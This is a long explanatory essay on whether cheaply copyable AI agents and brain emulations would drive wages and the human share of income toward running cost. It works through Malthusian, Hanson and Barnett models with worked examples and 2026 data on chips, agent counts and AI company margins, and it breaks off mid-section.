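# Malthusian competition among copyable AI agents and the shrinking human share

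## The Malthusian argument and why copying might revive it

Malthusian competition among AI agents is a possible future in which software workers multiply until most earn only enough to cover their running costs. These workers are *copyable agents*, meaning AI systems or computer models of human brains that their owners can duplicate with their skills intact. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, worked out what would happen to wages and population if people could copy themselves as software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked which kinds of agent would win the resulting competition, and returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014). Between them, they argue that human wages would fall along with those of the agents, and that the economy would gradually fill with agents that spend on little except growth.

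The argument borrows its mechanism from Thomas Robert Malthus, an English political economist who wrote in 1798 about people and farmland.

### How population absorbs a gain in income

Malthus thought that nothing could lift the poor out of poverty for long. Bostrom summarises the reasoning in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Better conditions let more of their children survive, the population outgrows the food supply, and hunger returns most people to *human subsistence*, the income a person needs to stay alive. The argument requires that people have more surviving children when they are richer, and that each further worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Land matters because it is a *fixed factor*, an input that investment cannot increase. A society is in a *Malthusian condition* when its population grows as fast as output allows, so that typical income stays near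 subsistence.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put the mechanism into a short model. Output is

Y = (AX)^α · L^(1−α)

where X is land, A the level of technology, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the importance of land. Income per worker is therefore y = (AX/L)^α, which better technology raises and more workers lower. Each adult spends a fraction γ of income on children, and a child costs ρ, so an adult raises γy/ρ of them. Every child in the model has a single parent. The population therefore holds steady when that number is one, which happens at an income of y = ρ/γ.

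Technology does not appear in the last expression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child costs 2, that adults spend a fifth of their income on children, and that α is one half. Income then settles at 10. Let there be 100 workers, and suppose an invention doubles A. Income rises to 14.1 and each adult raises 1.41 children, so the next generation has 141 workers earning 11.9 each. The one after has 168 workers earning 10.9, and the economy approaches 200 workers who earn 10 again. A plague has the opposite effect, leaving the survivors richer for a few generations until population growth brings income back down.

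The resting income depends on what a child costs and on how much of their income adults are willing to spend on children. "Subsistence" in this model is the income at which people replace themselves. A population that wanted fewer children would settle at a higher income.

Ashraf and Galor also tested the prediction that, before industrialization, better technology made countries more crowded without making them richer. They used the number of years since the people of a territory began to farm as a proxy for technology, because early farmers had a long head start in writing and transport. They compared 31 countries for which historians have estimated income in the year 1500, allowing for differences in geography. One percent more years since the start of farming was associated with 1.34 percent higher population density, but only 0.16 percent higher income per head. Land that was one percent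 more productive was associated with 0.58 percent higher density and 0.04 percent higher income per head. Neither income difference was statistically significant.

The evidence for the income half of this result is weaker. It rests on a few dozen reconstructed national incomes, and a true effect of about 0.4 would fall within the margin of error around the 0.16 estimate. The data are consistent with most of the gain going into extra people, but they are not precise enough to show whether all of it did. The evidence on density is stronger because Ashraf and Galor could use the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region, which affected when farming began and, they argue, had no other influence on density thousands of years later. The estimated effect of early farming on density was larger in this test. There are too few income figures to repeat the test for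 income.

### Why income escaped, and why the escape may not last

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) writes that the Industrial Revolution changed which input was scarce. Before it, land was scarce and people could multiply. Afterwards, machines and buildings could multiply while the number of workers grew slowly, so labour became scarce. Output in the advanced countries has since grown about twenty-fold, and Korinek says the returns to labour have risen by about as much.

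Average income can rise only while output grows faster than population. When Bostrom wrote in 2009, world population was growing at just over 1 percent a year, and the world economy had grown by an average of about 3 percent a year over three decades. Malthus did not expect either rate, and above all he did not expect rich people to have fewer children than poor people.

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom gives two reasons why births have lagged behind and argues that both may be temporary. One is that human preferences are out of evolutionary equilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, but hardly anyone wants to do that. People want sex and like raising children. Those desires produced enough offspring before contraception, but they no longer do. If technology and society stood still, Bostrom expects that a direct wish for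 offspring, or a dislike of birth control, would spread because people who have it leave more children. Cultural change could bring this about sooner than genetic change. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, have averaged nine children per woman and have kept growing although many members leave.

The other reason is that humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity.

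For humans the first of these is a distant threat at most. Hanson accepts that selection would eventually favour larger families, but points out that a few centuries is only about a dozen generations. If economic growth kept accelerating, it would soon exceed the fastest rate at which people can have babies, however many they wanted. Income per head would then have to rise, at least until someone built artificial wombs or raw materials or new ideas ran short. The Hutterite example also depends on grandchildren keeping their grandparents' wishes, which children in open societies often don't. Hanson replies that openness to outside ideas can itself pass from parent to child, so selection would act on that too.

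Copying removes both brakes on population growth. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, and it starts with the original's preferences, including any willingness to multiply. Bostrom estimates that a population of uploaded minds could double in days or less. This is a maximum rate because each mind needs hardware to run on, and Hanson expects the population to grow only as fast as factories can build new brains and bodies and somebody can pay for them. Even so, Bostrom concludes that the economy could not keep up with agents that reproduce freely. Unless society limited copying, a shortage of resources would limit it once average income was too low for agents to copy themselves often. In the terms of the Ashraf and Galor model, the cost of a new worker falls to the price of a machine, while the agents most eager to copy themselves become typical.

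### Wages, labour's share and the human share

The claim about human incomes needs some definitions, because "humans will lose out" can mean several things.

The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output that one more unit of it yields. If ten workers on a farm harvest 100 sacks and eleven harvest 106, the marginal product of labour is 6 sacks. Barnett (2025) explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this sets the wage in a competitive market. An employer who pays the eleventh worker more than 6 sacks loses money, and a rival will hire that worker away if the offer is much lower. The marginal product falls as more workers are added to the same farm, and to an employer, an AI system that can do everything a worker can do is another worker.

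The *labour share* is the fraction of all income paid as wages. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson put it at about two-thirds in rich countries. The *human share* is the fraction of all income or wealth that belongs to humans, whether from wages, property or transfers. The two are easy to confuse today because every wage earner is human.

Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 65 and property owners 35, and all of them are human. The labour share is 65 percent and the human share is 100 percent. If machines owned by humans come to do nearly all the work, and total income grows to 1,000 with only 10 paid in wages, the labour share falls to 1 percent while the human share stays at 100 percent. If income instead stays at 100, and brain emulations that own themselves take every job and collect the 65 in wages, the labour share is still 65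 percent but the human share falls to 35 percent.

Neither fraction measures how well people live. If humans in the economy of 1,000 owned only half the property, they would receive 505, which is about half of all income and five times what they had before.

### Hanson's emulations and Bostrom's multipolar world

Hanson's version of the argument concerns *emulations* (he also calls them uploads or "ems"), computer models of particular human brains that behave as those people would. In 1994 he supposed that engineers might learn to copy a brain piece by piece, without understanding how the whole works, before anyone could design an equal mind from scratch. The first emulations would find jobs, lenders would pay for copies, and wages would drop while total wealth rose. People who chose not to be copied many times over could live well on their investments, but should expect their descendants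 to become "a rich but marginalized lineage". His later book *The Age of Em* describes this world in detail, including how one emulation could be trained for a job and copied a million times, and how the economy may double every few weeks.

A reviewer of that book at Econlib, an economics site, called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but granted that it applies once minds can be copied like software. One can therefore think Malthus was wrong about the past two centuries and still take the new argument seriously. Barnett makes the argument about wages for AI systems that can replace people in every task, so that part doesn't depend on copying brains.

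Bostrom's fullest treatment is the chapter "Multipolar scenarios" in *Superintelligence*. A *multipolar world* is one in which no single power or system can impose its decisions on all the others. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17* lists the starting conditions of the chapter's economic scenario: substitutes for human labour are cheap and arrive quickly, there is little regulation, and the law protects property well. Cheap substitutes and light regulation push wages down, but secure property rights protect people who own something. In Bostrom's scenario, humans with capital become very wealthy even as their wages vanish. The starting conditions are therefore not enough to produce a bleak outcome for humans as a whole.

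### The argument in six premises

Neither author states the case as a numbered proof. Put together from both, it runs as follows.

1. An agent's owner can copy it for about the cost of the hardware. Hanson's guess in 2008 was that the first machine with a human-level mind might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

2. Copying goes on until an agent earns only its *running cost*, meaning hardware, energy and upkeep. This is the agent's counterpart of human subsistence.

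3. Human wages follow, perhaps to below human subsistence. In a world of human workers, hunger puts a floor under wages, because starvation shrinks the workforce. After *full automation*, the point at which machines can do every job a human can do, the floor is whatever a machine costs to run. Wages may well rise first: Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expects them to do so while computers hold only a few jobs and make the remaining human work more valuable. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

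4. Agents and owners who spend least on anything but growth gain ground on the rest. This is *selection*, the process by which types that reproduce or accumulate faster become a larger part of the whole.

5. Human property grows more slowly than the rest of the economy, or humans cannot hold on to it.

6. No power can opt out without falling behind. A country that restricted copying, or taxed agents to support its people, would lose ground to countries that did neither. Bostrom thinks that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could escape this.

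The conclusion is that most agents end up with incomes near subsistence, and that the human share tends to zero for good.

Cheap copying and open competition for jobs lead to low pay for agents and, with full automation, for humans too. They don't determine who owns the hardware. If humans owned and kept all of it, the human share could stay at 100 percent even with wages at zero, so the conclusion about humans needs the premise about property. That premise drops or weakens one of Bostrom's starting conditions. If property were perfectly secure, humans could lose share only by saving less than others, earning lower returns or giving their wealth away, and they might grow richer even as their share fell.

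The words "for good" imply *lock-in*, a state of affairs that those living in it can no longer change. A government strong enough to tax and to limit copying could reverse low pay or a small human share, so neither is lock-in by itself. They become permanent if every government that tries to reverse them loses out to rival powers, or if humans can no longer make any government act for them.

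## How copying sets the pay of an AI worker

Hanson argues that copying drives pay down to the cost of running the worker. His argument starts with an upload, a person who now runs as software, deciding whether to let somebody copy her. She judges each offer by the life the copy would have. The owners of AI agents in 2026 make this decision for them, which changes parts of the argument.

### The contract lawyer

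In the 1994 article, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would have her skills but otherwise start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

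A lender can pay for the copy's brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan out of its wages. The lawyer then agrees to be copied if the wage, after repayments, leaves enough for a life worth having. The lowest wage she will accept is lower if she enjoys the company of copies and higher if she dislikes competing with them for work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and that a copy needs $6,000 a year for loan repayments and $4,000 for energy and upkeep. Two uploads, Ada and Ben, both make copies of themselves at this wage, and each new lawyer pushes it down a little. Ben wants each copy to have $20,000 a year left over, so he stops when the wage reaches $30,000. Ada thinks a copy's life is worth living with $2,000 left over, so she continues until the wage reaches $12,000. By then the lawyers who want more have left the trade, and most of those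 who remain are copies of Ada.

Ada might see this coming and make fewer copies to protect her own wage. That works only if no one else is as willing to be copied, so Hanson assumes there are "a few" such uploads, which he defines in a footnote as enough that they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high. The wage then falls even if all the other lawyers refuse to be copied. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones would have lost their work.

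Hanson expects the process to be slower in some trades. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. A large family of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work, though he thinks uniformity could help a family build a reputation in contract law. New workers also learn most of a job by watching colleagues, which takes time. Uploads can still enter a trade in which none of them is trained. If the wage there exceeds what an upload needs, including the cost of learning the trade, somebody can borrow money to make copies who will learn it.

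### The wage formula

Hanson later condensed the argument into a formula, which io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* gives in his own words. The wage for a type of job falls to

hardware rental and running + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

A likely reason for the last term is that training money is gone once spent. If two equally good families of copies have trained for the same job, each gains by undercutting the other as long as the wage is above the cost of hardware. A family that foresees this will not train unless it expects to earn something extra.

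Suppose hardware and energy cost $10,000 per copy each year, repayments for training one original are $2 million a year, and a second family will enter for an extra $1,000 per copy. The two families share the work equally.

| Jobs of this type | Copies per family | Training cost per copy | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | $400,000 | $411,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | $4,000 | $15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $4 | $11,004 |

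An AI worker's pay falls close to its running cost only where many copies do the same job. Workers with a rare speciality still earn high wages, but they don't get rich, because nearly all of that money goes to repaying whoever financed their training.

Running cost sets a floor on pay because nobody keeps an agent running for long if it earns less than its hardware and energy cost. That floor depends partly on whether the cost covers rest as well as work. In an interview with io9, Hanson compares an emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen with a copy that works for eight hours and then ends. The second needs a third of the hardware per hour of work, so he expects most emulated workers to be of that kind. In the example above, using such copies would cut the hardware and energy cost from $10,000 to about $3,300. Hanson also allows that pay could settle above the floor if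 no capable upload thought copies worth making at such wages, though he expects selection to remove that limit.

### When pay would stay above the floor

The argument assumes that people can legally make copies, that newcomers can enter a trade, that lenders can collect on their loans, and that the copies do not form a cartel.

Competitors can enter a trade easily where training is cheap or the market is large. In a trade with ten jobs, a family that already has the work to itself pays $210,000 per copy and can charge almost $411,000 before it becomes worthwhile for a second family to train for the work. With 1,000 jobs, the gap between what the family pays and what it can charge is only $3,000. Hanson mentions two sources of competition that avoid training costs. Pirates could steal a trained copy and put it to work, and some emulations might offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone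 to copy.

Hanson defends his assumption about loans in more detail than any other. A copy that earns barely more than it needs has good reason to default. He suggests that lenders could refuse any upload whose relatives have deliberately defaulted, or lend to the whole family together, if the law allows it. Otherwise, the risk of default would raise interest rates, and the wage floor would rise with them. Uploads with savings could still pay for copies, so weak enforcement would slow the fall in wages more than prevent it.

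A cartel is a more serious problem for the argument, and Hanson raises it himself. He compares trained uploads with software, which sells for much more than the cost of making another copy because the seller has to recover the cost of development. He suggests that some families might let a central authority set the number of copies to keep prices up. Without such a rule, if the wage is $15,000 and an additional copy costs $10,000 to run, each member can gain $5,000 by making one more copy, but the wage falls when they all do it. A family that controls its members can hold the price just below the level at which a rival would enter.

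Governments could also ban or limit copying. Hanson expects a ban to delay uploads only until another country develops them, unless there is a world government or a strong treaty, and thinks people might copy in secret even then. He also thinks that the further a minimum wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesses would hide copies from the authorities, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. If a limit on the number of copies did hold, it would keep pay above running cost, and the difference would go to whoever had permission to run a copy.

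### Agents that have owners

An AI agent in 2026 is a running session of a model that belongs to a company. The price customers pay the company to run the model takes the place of a wage. It is usually charged by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The company adds sessions as long as it expects each new one to bring in more than it costs.

An owned agent therefore has no equivalent of Ada's $2,000 minimum, and can work for $2,000 less than an upload with the same skills who owns herself. But its owner controls copying as a family with complete control over its members would. No session can copy itself to compete with the others, so the model's price can stay above running cost. The price falls only if other models compete with it or its owner expects to earn more by selling more.

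Hanson told io9 that supply and demand determine the price of an emulation's work but not whether the emulation is a slave or a citizen. He added that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. An agent that earns only its running cost leaves nothing for an owner to take. Ownership matters a great deal when an agent earns more than that, because an owned agent's surplus goes to its owner, whereas a self-owning agent could save the surplus and buy hardware, so that part of the economy's wealth would belong to agents.

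How far prices can exceed costs depends on the competition between models. Many Chinese developers publish their models so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them, which is close to Hanson's open-source emulations. This has not yet taken most of the business away from the leading American companies. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. One explanation, from the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, is that the companies with the best models also keep reducing the cost of any given level of performance, so open models have to compete with better models that are also getting cheaper.

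### How many agents the hardware could run

An owner can copy a model in moments but needs a chip to run each additional group of sessions. This need for chips keeps growth much slower than Bostrom imagined for uploads, whose population he thought might double in a few days. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Agents have multiplied faster because each chip can now run more of them. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

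In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group whose staff include You and Li, published an estimate of how many agents the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run. Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory whose supply limits how many chips companies can make. Epoch took projected shipments of this memory, calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 they would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once. It counted one continuously running session as one agent.

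Stewart estimates that the chips could run 30 to 170 million agents at a time on the most capable models. For one of these models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the estimate is 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. An agent running nonstop works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so the most capable agents would supply as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

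These are counts of hours, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch's staff tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on their own work tasks, and none met the standard they expect of an employee. The estimate also counts every chip as running agents all the time, though developers need many chips for training and research, and delays in building data centres could keep some out of use. If only a fifth of the hardware served customers, as Li and Bye assume when they estimate revenue, the range for the best models would fall to 6–34 million.

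The cost of running an agent can also be roughly estimated in dollars. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which Nvidia ran 57.5 agents at once on each GB300, compared with 1.4 on the older H200. A megawatt supported 61,400 agents, or about 16 watts each, which costs $14 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware costs more. If a chip with its share of the building costs $60,000 and lasts five years, each agent on the cheap model needs about $210 of hardware a year. By Epoch's counts, an agent on Claude Fable 5 needs 30 to 60 times as much hardware, which would cost between $7,000 and $13,000 a year. The chip price is invented, and Nvidia was testing its own product, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. Even the higher figure buys about as many hours of work as four employees provide, and a person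 who does the same work has to compete with that price.

### Who keeps the surplus while chips are scarce

Hanson's formula applies "when we can make lots of em computers fast", which is not yet true of AI chips. Jaime Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

An AI agent's running cost includes the rent on its chips, which rises when chips are scarce. Suppose an agent's work is worth $50 an hour to customers, and its hardware costs $1 an hour to build and power. If anyone can add hardware and several equally good models are available, competition brings the price down to a little over $1, and customers keep most of the $50. If there are chips for only a thousand agents and ten thousand customers want one, the price rises towards $50. The difference goes to whoever has the least competition. If there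 are many similar models, their owners bid against each other for chips, and the difference goes to the chip owners as rent. If one model is much better than the rest and several suppliers offer chips, the model's owner can keep more of it. In every case the agent itself earns its running cost, which may be $1 or nearly $50.

Chip makers appear to be doing best, judging by the accounts for 2026. In the quarter ended October 25, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, with a gross margin of 74.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). On average, its products sold for about four times their direct production cost. Part of that markup pays for research, but much of what model owners count as running cost goes to other companies as profit.

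Model owners have kept much less. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Excluding stock-based pay and a donation programme, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the previous quarter. The company mainly blamed computing capacity bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. One would expect this if chips were scarce and suppliers could charge more as a result. Figures from Sacra, a market research firm, imply that Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, up from 48 percent a quarter earlier. Some of this spending was on training and research, so the remaining 42 percent is not the margin on running a model.

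OpenAI's position in 2025 was worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, using accounts made public by the press. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. A loss like this is partly an investment in future models and doesn't show that current ones sell below cost.

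Customers' gains are harder to tell because they depend on which price one follows. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later a newer OpenAI model matched it for 0.04 cents. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66 percent a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competition and better technology eliminate that premium.

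Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a different result using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The price of the same model fell by only about 10 percent a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52 percent a year, though this estimate changes a good deal without the benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use so many more tokens on each task. Of these measures, the price per task is the closest to the wage in Hanson's argument, which he specifies is per product and not per hour.

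The two studies are compatible. Last year's performance now costs very little because it takes far less hardware, but customers who want the best available work still pay about as much per task as before, probably for a better result. Chips can stay expensive as long as enough customers want the best. Neither study measured what the work was worth to customers, so their share of the surplus could be larger than the combined share of Nvidia and the model owners, or much smaller.

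Prices would come closer to Hanson's formula if the supply of chips caught up with demand. Li and Bye calculate that, at current prices, a fifth of the coming hardware would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows even faster than it has, there will be more agents than customers want at today's prices. There are already signs of pressure on prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

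A glut could even push prices below full running cost for a time. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A company that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them does better to sell an agent's work for anything above the price of electricity than to leave the chips idle. Prices could stay that low until enough chips wore out and weren't replaced.

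## Human wages when machines can do every job

If a machine can do a person's job, employers won't pay the person much more than the machine costs. Under full automation this is true of every job, so wages depend on how the cost of a machine worker changes as the economy grows. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which later papers date to 2001, Hanson concluded that after an early rise, wages could fall about as fast as computer prices.

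### Why wages follow the price of computers

In Hanson's simplest model, output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, from factories to education, and A is the level of technology. The exponents measure how much each input matters. If α is 0.25, one percent more labour adds about a quarter of a percent to output. The wage equals labour's marginal product, αY/L.

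Ordinary computers make people more productive, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant, while machine workers replace people. Hanson therefore counts machine workers as labour and writes L = H + U, where H is the number of humans and U the number of machine workers. An ordinary computer and a machine worker have the same price, P, which falls steadily.

An investor who buys a computer gives up the interest on the money, and the machine loses value because next year's will be cheaper. If the interest rate is I and computer prices fall at a rate p, a computer that sells for P has to earn (I + p)P a year to be worth buying.

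At first a worker's wage is lower than that, so nobody builds machine workers. U is zero, the wage is αY/H, and it rises with output per person. Meanwhile, the amount that a computer has to earn falls with P until it meets the wage. Investors then start to build machine workers, and they go on until another worker would earn no more than another ordinary computer. From then on,

wage = (I + p)P

People earn this wage too, because they do the same work as the machines. If I and p stay constant, wages fall at the same rate as P. Only an interest rate that kept rising very quickly could stop wages from falling.

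Suppose a machine worker costs $40,000, interest is 50 percent a year and computer prices fall at 35 percent a year. Interest would have to be high because few people would lend at today's rates in an economy growing this fast. To cover the interest and the fall in its price, the machine needs to earn 85 percent of its price a year, or $34,000. Two years later, a new machine costs $20,000 and needs to earn $17,000. After ten years, a new machine needs to earn about $1,060 a year, and a person in the same job earns the same amount, regardless of what food and rent cost.

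### Hanson's base case

Hanson chose numbers that he considered conservative. The exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year. The growth rate of output is then

before machine workers: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent

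after: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent

The top of each fraction adds up the sources of growth, and the division allows for the extra capital that a growing economy builds. In the second line, labour's exponent of 0.25 multiplies the fall in computer prices instead of the slow growth of the human population. World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Since the wage is αY/L, the workforce's growth rate must equal output's growth rate plus the rate at which wages fall, or 45 + 35 = 80 percent a year. These are continuous rates, so the workforce doubles about every ten months. After ten years, output is 90 times as large, the workforce is about 2,900 times as large, and the wage is one thirty-second of what it was. This is the Malthusian result, with a population that grows faster than output. Humans could still grow richer if they kept a constant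 fraction of the capital.

Hanson also built a model in which machines take over jobs gradually. He ranks jobs by people's advantage over machines, measured as the number of machine workers one person is worth in each job. Machines start with the jobs where that advantage is smallest. A person's wage equals a machine's wage multiplied by the person's advantage in the job at the border between those done by machines and those done by people.

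Suppose machines earn $20,000 and a person is worth two of them in the border job, so people earn $40,000. In Hanson's illustration, this advantage triples between the job a quarter of the way along the line and the job three quarters of the way along. If output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines cross that distance in four years. Machine wages have then fallen by three quarters, to $5,000. People have moved into jobs where they are worth six machines each, so their wages have fallen by only a quarter, to $30,000.

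Human wages can't keep rising if there is a limit to how much better people are than machines at their best job. If a person can never do the work of more than six machines, human wages eventually halve every two years as well. Wages could keep rising if the advantage had no limit and grew quickly enough or, in another of Hanson's variants, if buyers insisted on humans for some jobs.

The timing depends most on the assumption that P falls steadily. What matters to an employer is the cost of work at a given level of performance, which has been falling far faster than Hanson assumed, even though chip rental prices have recently risen. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reports that renting an Nvidia B200 cost slightly under $5 an hour in January 2026 and $5.50 to $5.80 later. Nvidia's markup also leaves room for chip prices to fall without any technical progress,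 and Epoch AI notes that some custom-made chips are already better value.

### Barnett's short run and long run

Barnett uses a simpler formula, Y = A · L^a · K^b, and pays more attention to which input runs short. AI workers can multiply much faster than other capital. Doubling the American railway network, for example, would take a huge amount of planning and many permits. So for a while there could be far too many workers for the available roads, factories and machines.

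With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, a tenfold increase in labour cuts the wage by 60 percent. If capital then grows tenfold too, the wage recovers to 21 percent below its starting level, and a 26 percent improvement in technology closes the remaining gap. The early loss therefore depends on how long capital takes to catch up.

Barnett thinks the recovery might come quickly. AI systems would do research and help build railways and factories, so wages might hold steady or rise for many years after companies had deployed AI widely. He doubts this would last, because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As progress slows, each additional worker adds less, because land and energy don't grow with the workforce.

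His example is food. Farmland could hold computers instead, so a large enough population of AI workers would push up the price of land, and a person might then be unable to earn enough to eat.

How much growth this would take depends on how important land is. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 percent and see no appreciable rise. If land has an exponent of 0.05, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold without technological progress, output grows about 700-fold and wages fall by 29 percent. Cutting wages to a tenth in this way would require 10^20 times as much labour and capital.

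Land rents, however, rise 700-fold along with output. If farmers can replace fields with greenhouses and equipment as easily as the formula assumes, a wage buys 29 percent less food. But if each meal needs as much land as before, and rent makes up a twentieth of its cost today, the meal becomes about 36 times as expensive. Barnett's example therefore holds only if land is hard to replace in farming and technology has stopped reducing the land needed per meal.

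In principle, some natural resource could be essential and have no substitute, and its owners would then end up with nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think this unlikely in the foreseeable future, and point out that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

Barnett puts the odds of wages falling below subsistence at 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125, using his own judgement rather than calculating them from the formula. He considers 1 in 3 a somewhat low probability, because he expects progress to support wages in the near term. That figure also allows for laws that protect workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI systems with management and government. Because natural resources are such a small part of costs, a wage collapse by 2045 would more likely come from a shortage of capital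 than of land. Land has more time to become scarce by 2125, though a century of rapid progress could also make it matter less.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Even a worker who is worse at every task can have a comparative advantage in one.

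*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses the example of a farm to explain the limits of this. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or carry 5 ton-miles of goods (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of carrying for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough should have the horse plough one acre, which frees the tractor to carry another 10 ton-miles.

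Suppose carrying pays $1 a ton-mile, and a horse carries 10 ton-miles a day and costs $6 a day to keep. The horse brings in $10 a day, so the farmer keeps it. If more tractors arrive and the price of carrying drops to 50 cents, the horse brings in $5 a day and the farmer gets rid of it, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing hasn't changed.

Both sides in this example gain if they trade, but the principle doesn't guarantee that the gain will be enough to live on. As Barnett says, anyone can find a job at a low enough wage, so the important question is what the job pays.

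In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) derives the limit on pay. Once machines can do a task, a person who does it saves the computing time a machine would have needed. If an hour of somebody's work would take a machine three hours on a chip that rents for $5.50 an hour, no employer will pay that person more than $16.50 an hour. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because the chip always has some other use. Restrepo also explains why people and machines wouldn't divide the tasks between them. In trade theory, a large enough country makes both goods itself and sets their prices, and the machine economy would eventually be in that position.

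Copying makes it so large. The farm has only one tractor, so the horse is valuable because it frees the tractor for other work. A farmer who could copy the tractor for a few dollars would do that instead of using the horse. Commenters on Maxwell Tabarrok's post about horses, discussed below, make this objection.

How wages reach the limit depends on what slows automation. If chips are scarce, Restrepo finds that machines take over gradually and total wages rise as they do. If chips are plentiful and software is the obstacle, wages change much more abruptly. A profession earns a scarcity premium as long as machines can't do its last essential task. Once they can, pay drops immediately to the cost of the computing time needed to do the work.

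### When more machines raise wages

One objection to Barnett is that he counts AI as labor when it should count as capital. Companies buy chips as they once bought power looms and locomotives, and more capital has raised wages throughout the industrial age.

The economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, makes it possible to test this, because he treats robots and computers as capital from the start. He finds that the label settles nothing. The effect on wages depends on how closely machines can replace people, and on returns to scale, meaning what happens to output when all the inputs double. Here is the wage of a single worker under three of his formulas, with every technology term set to 1:

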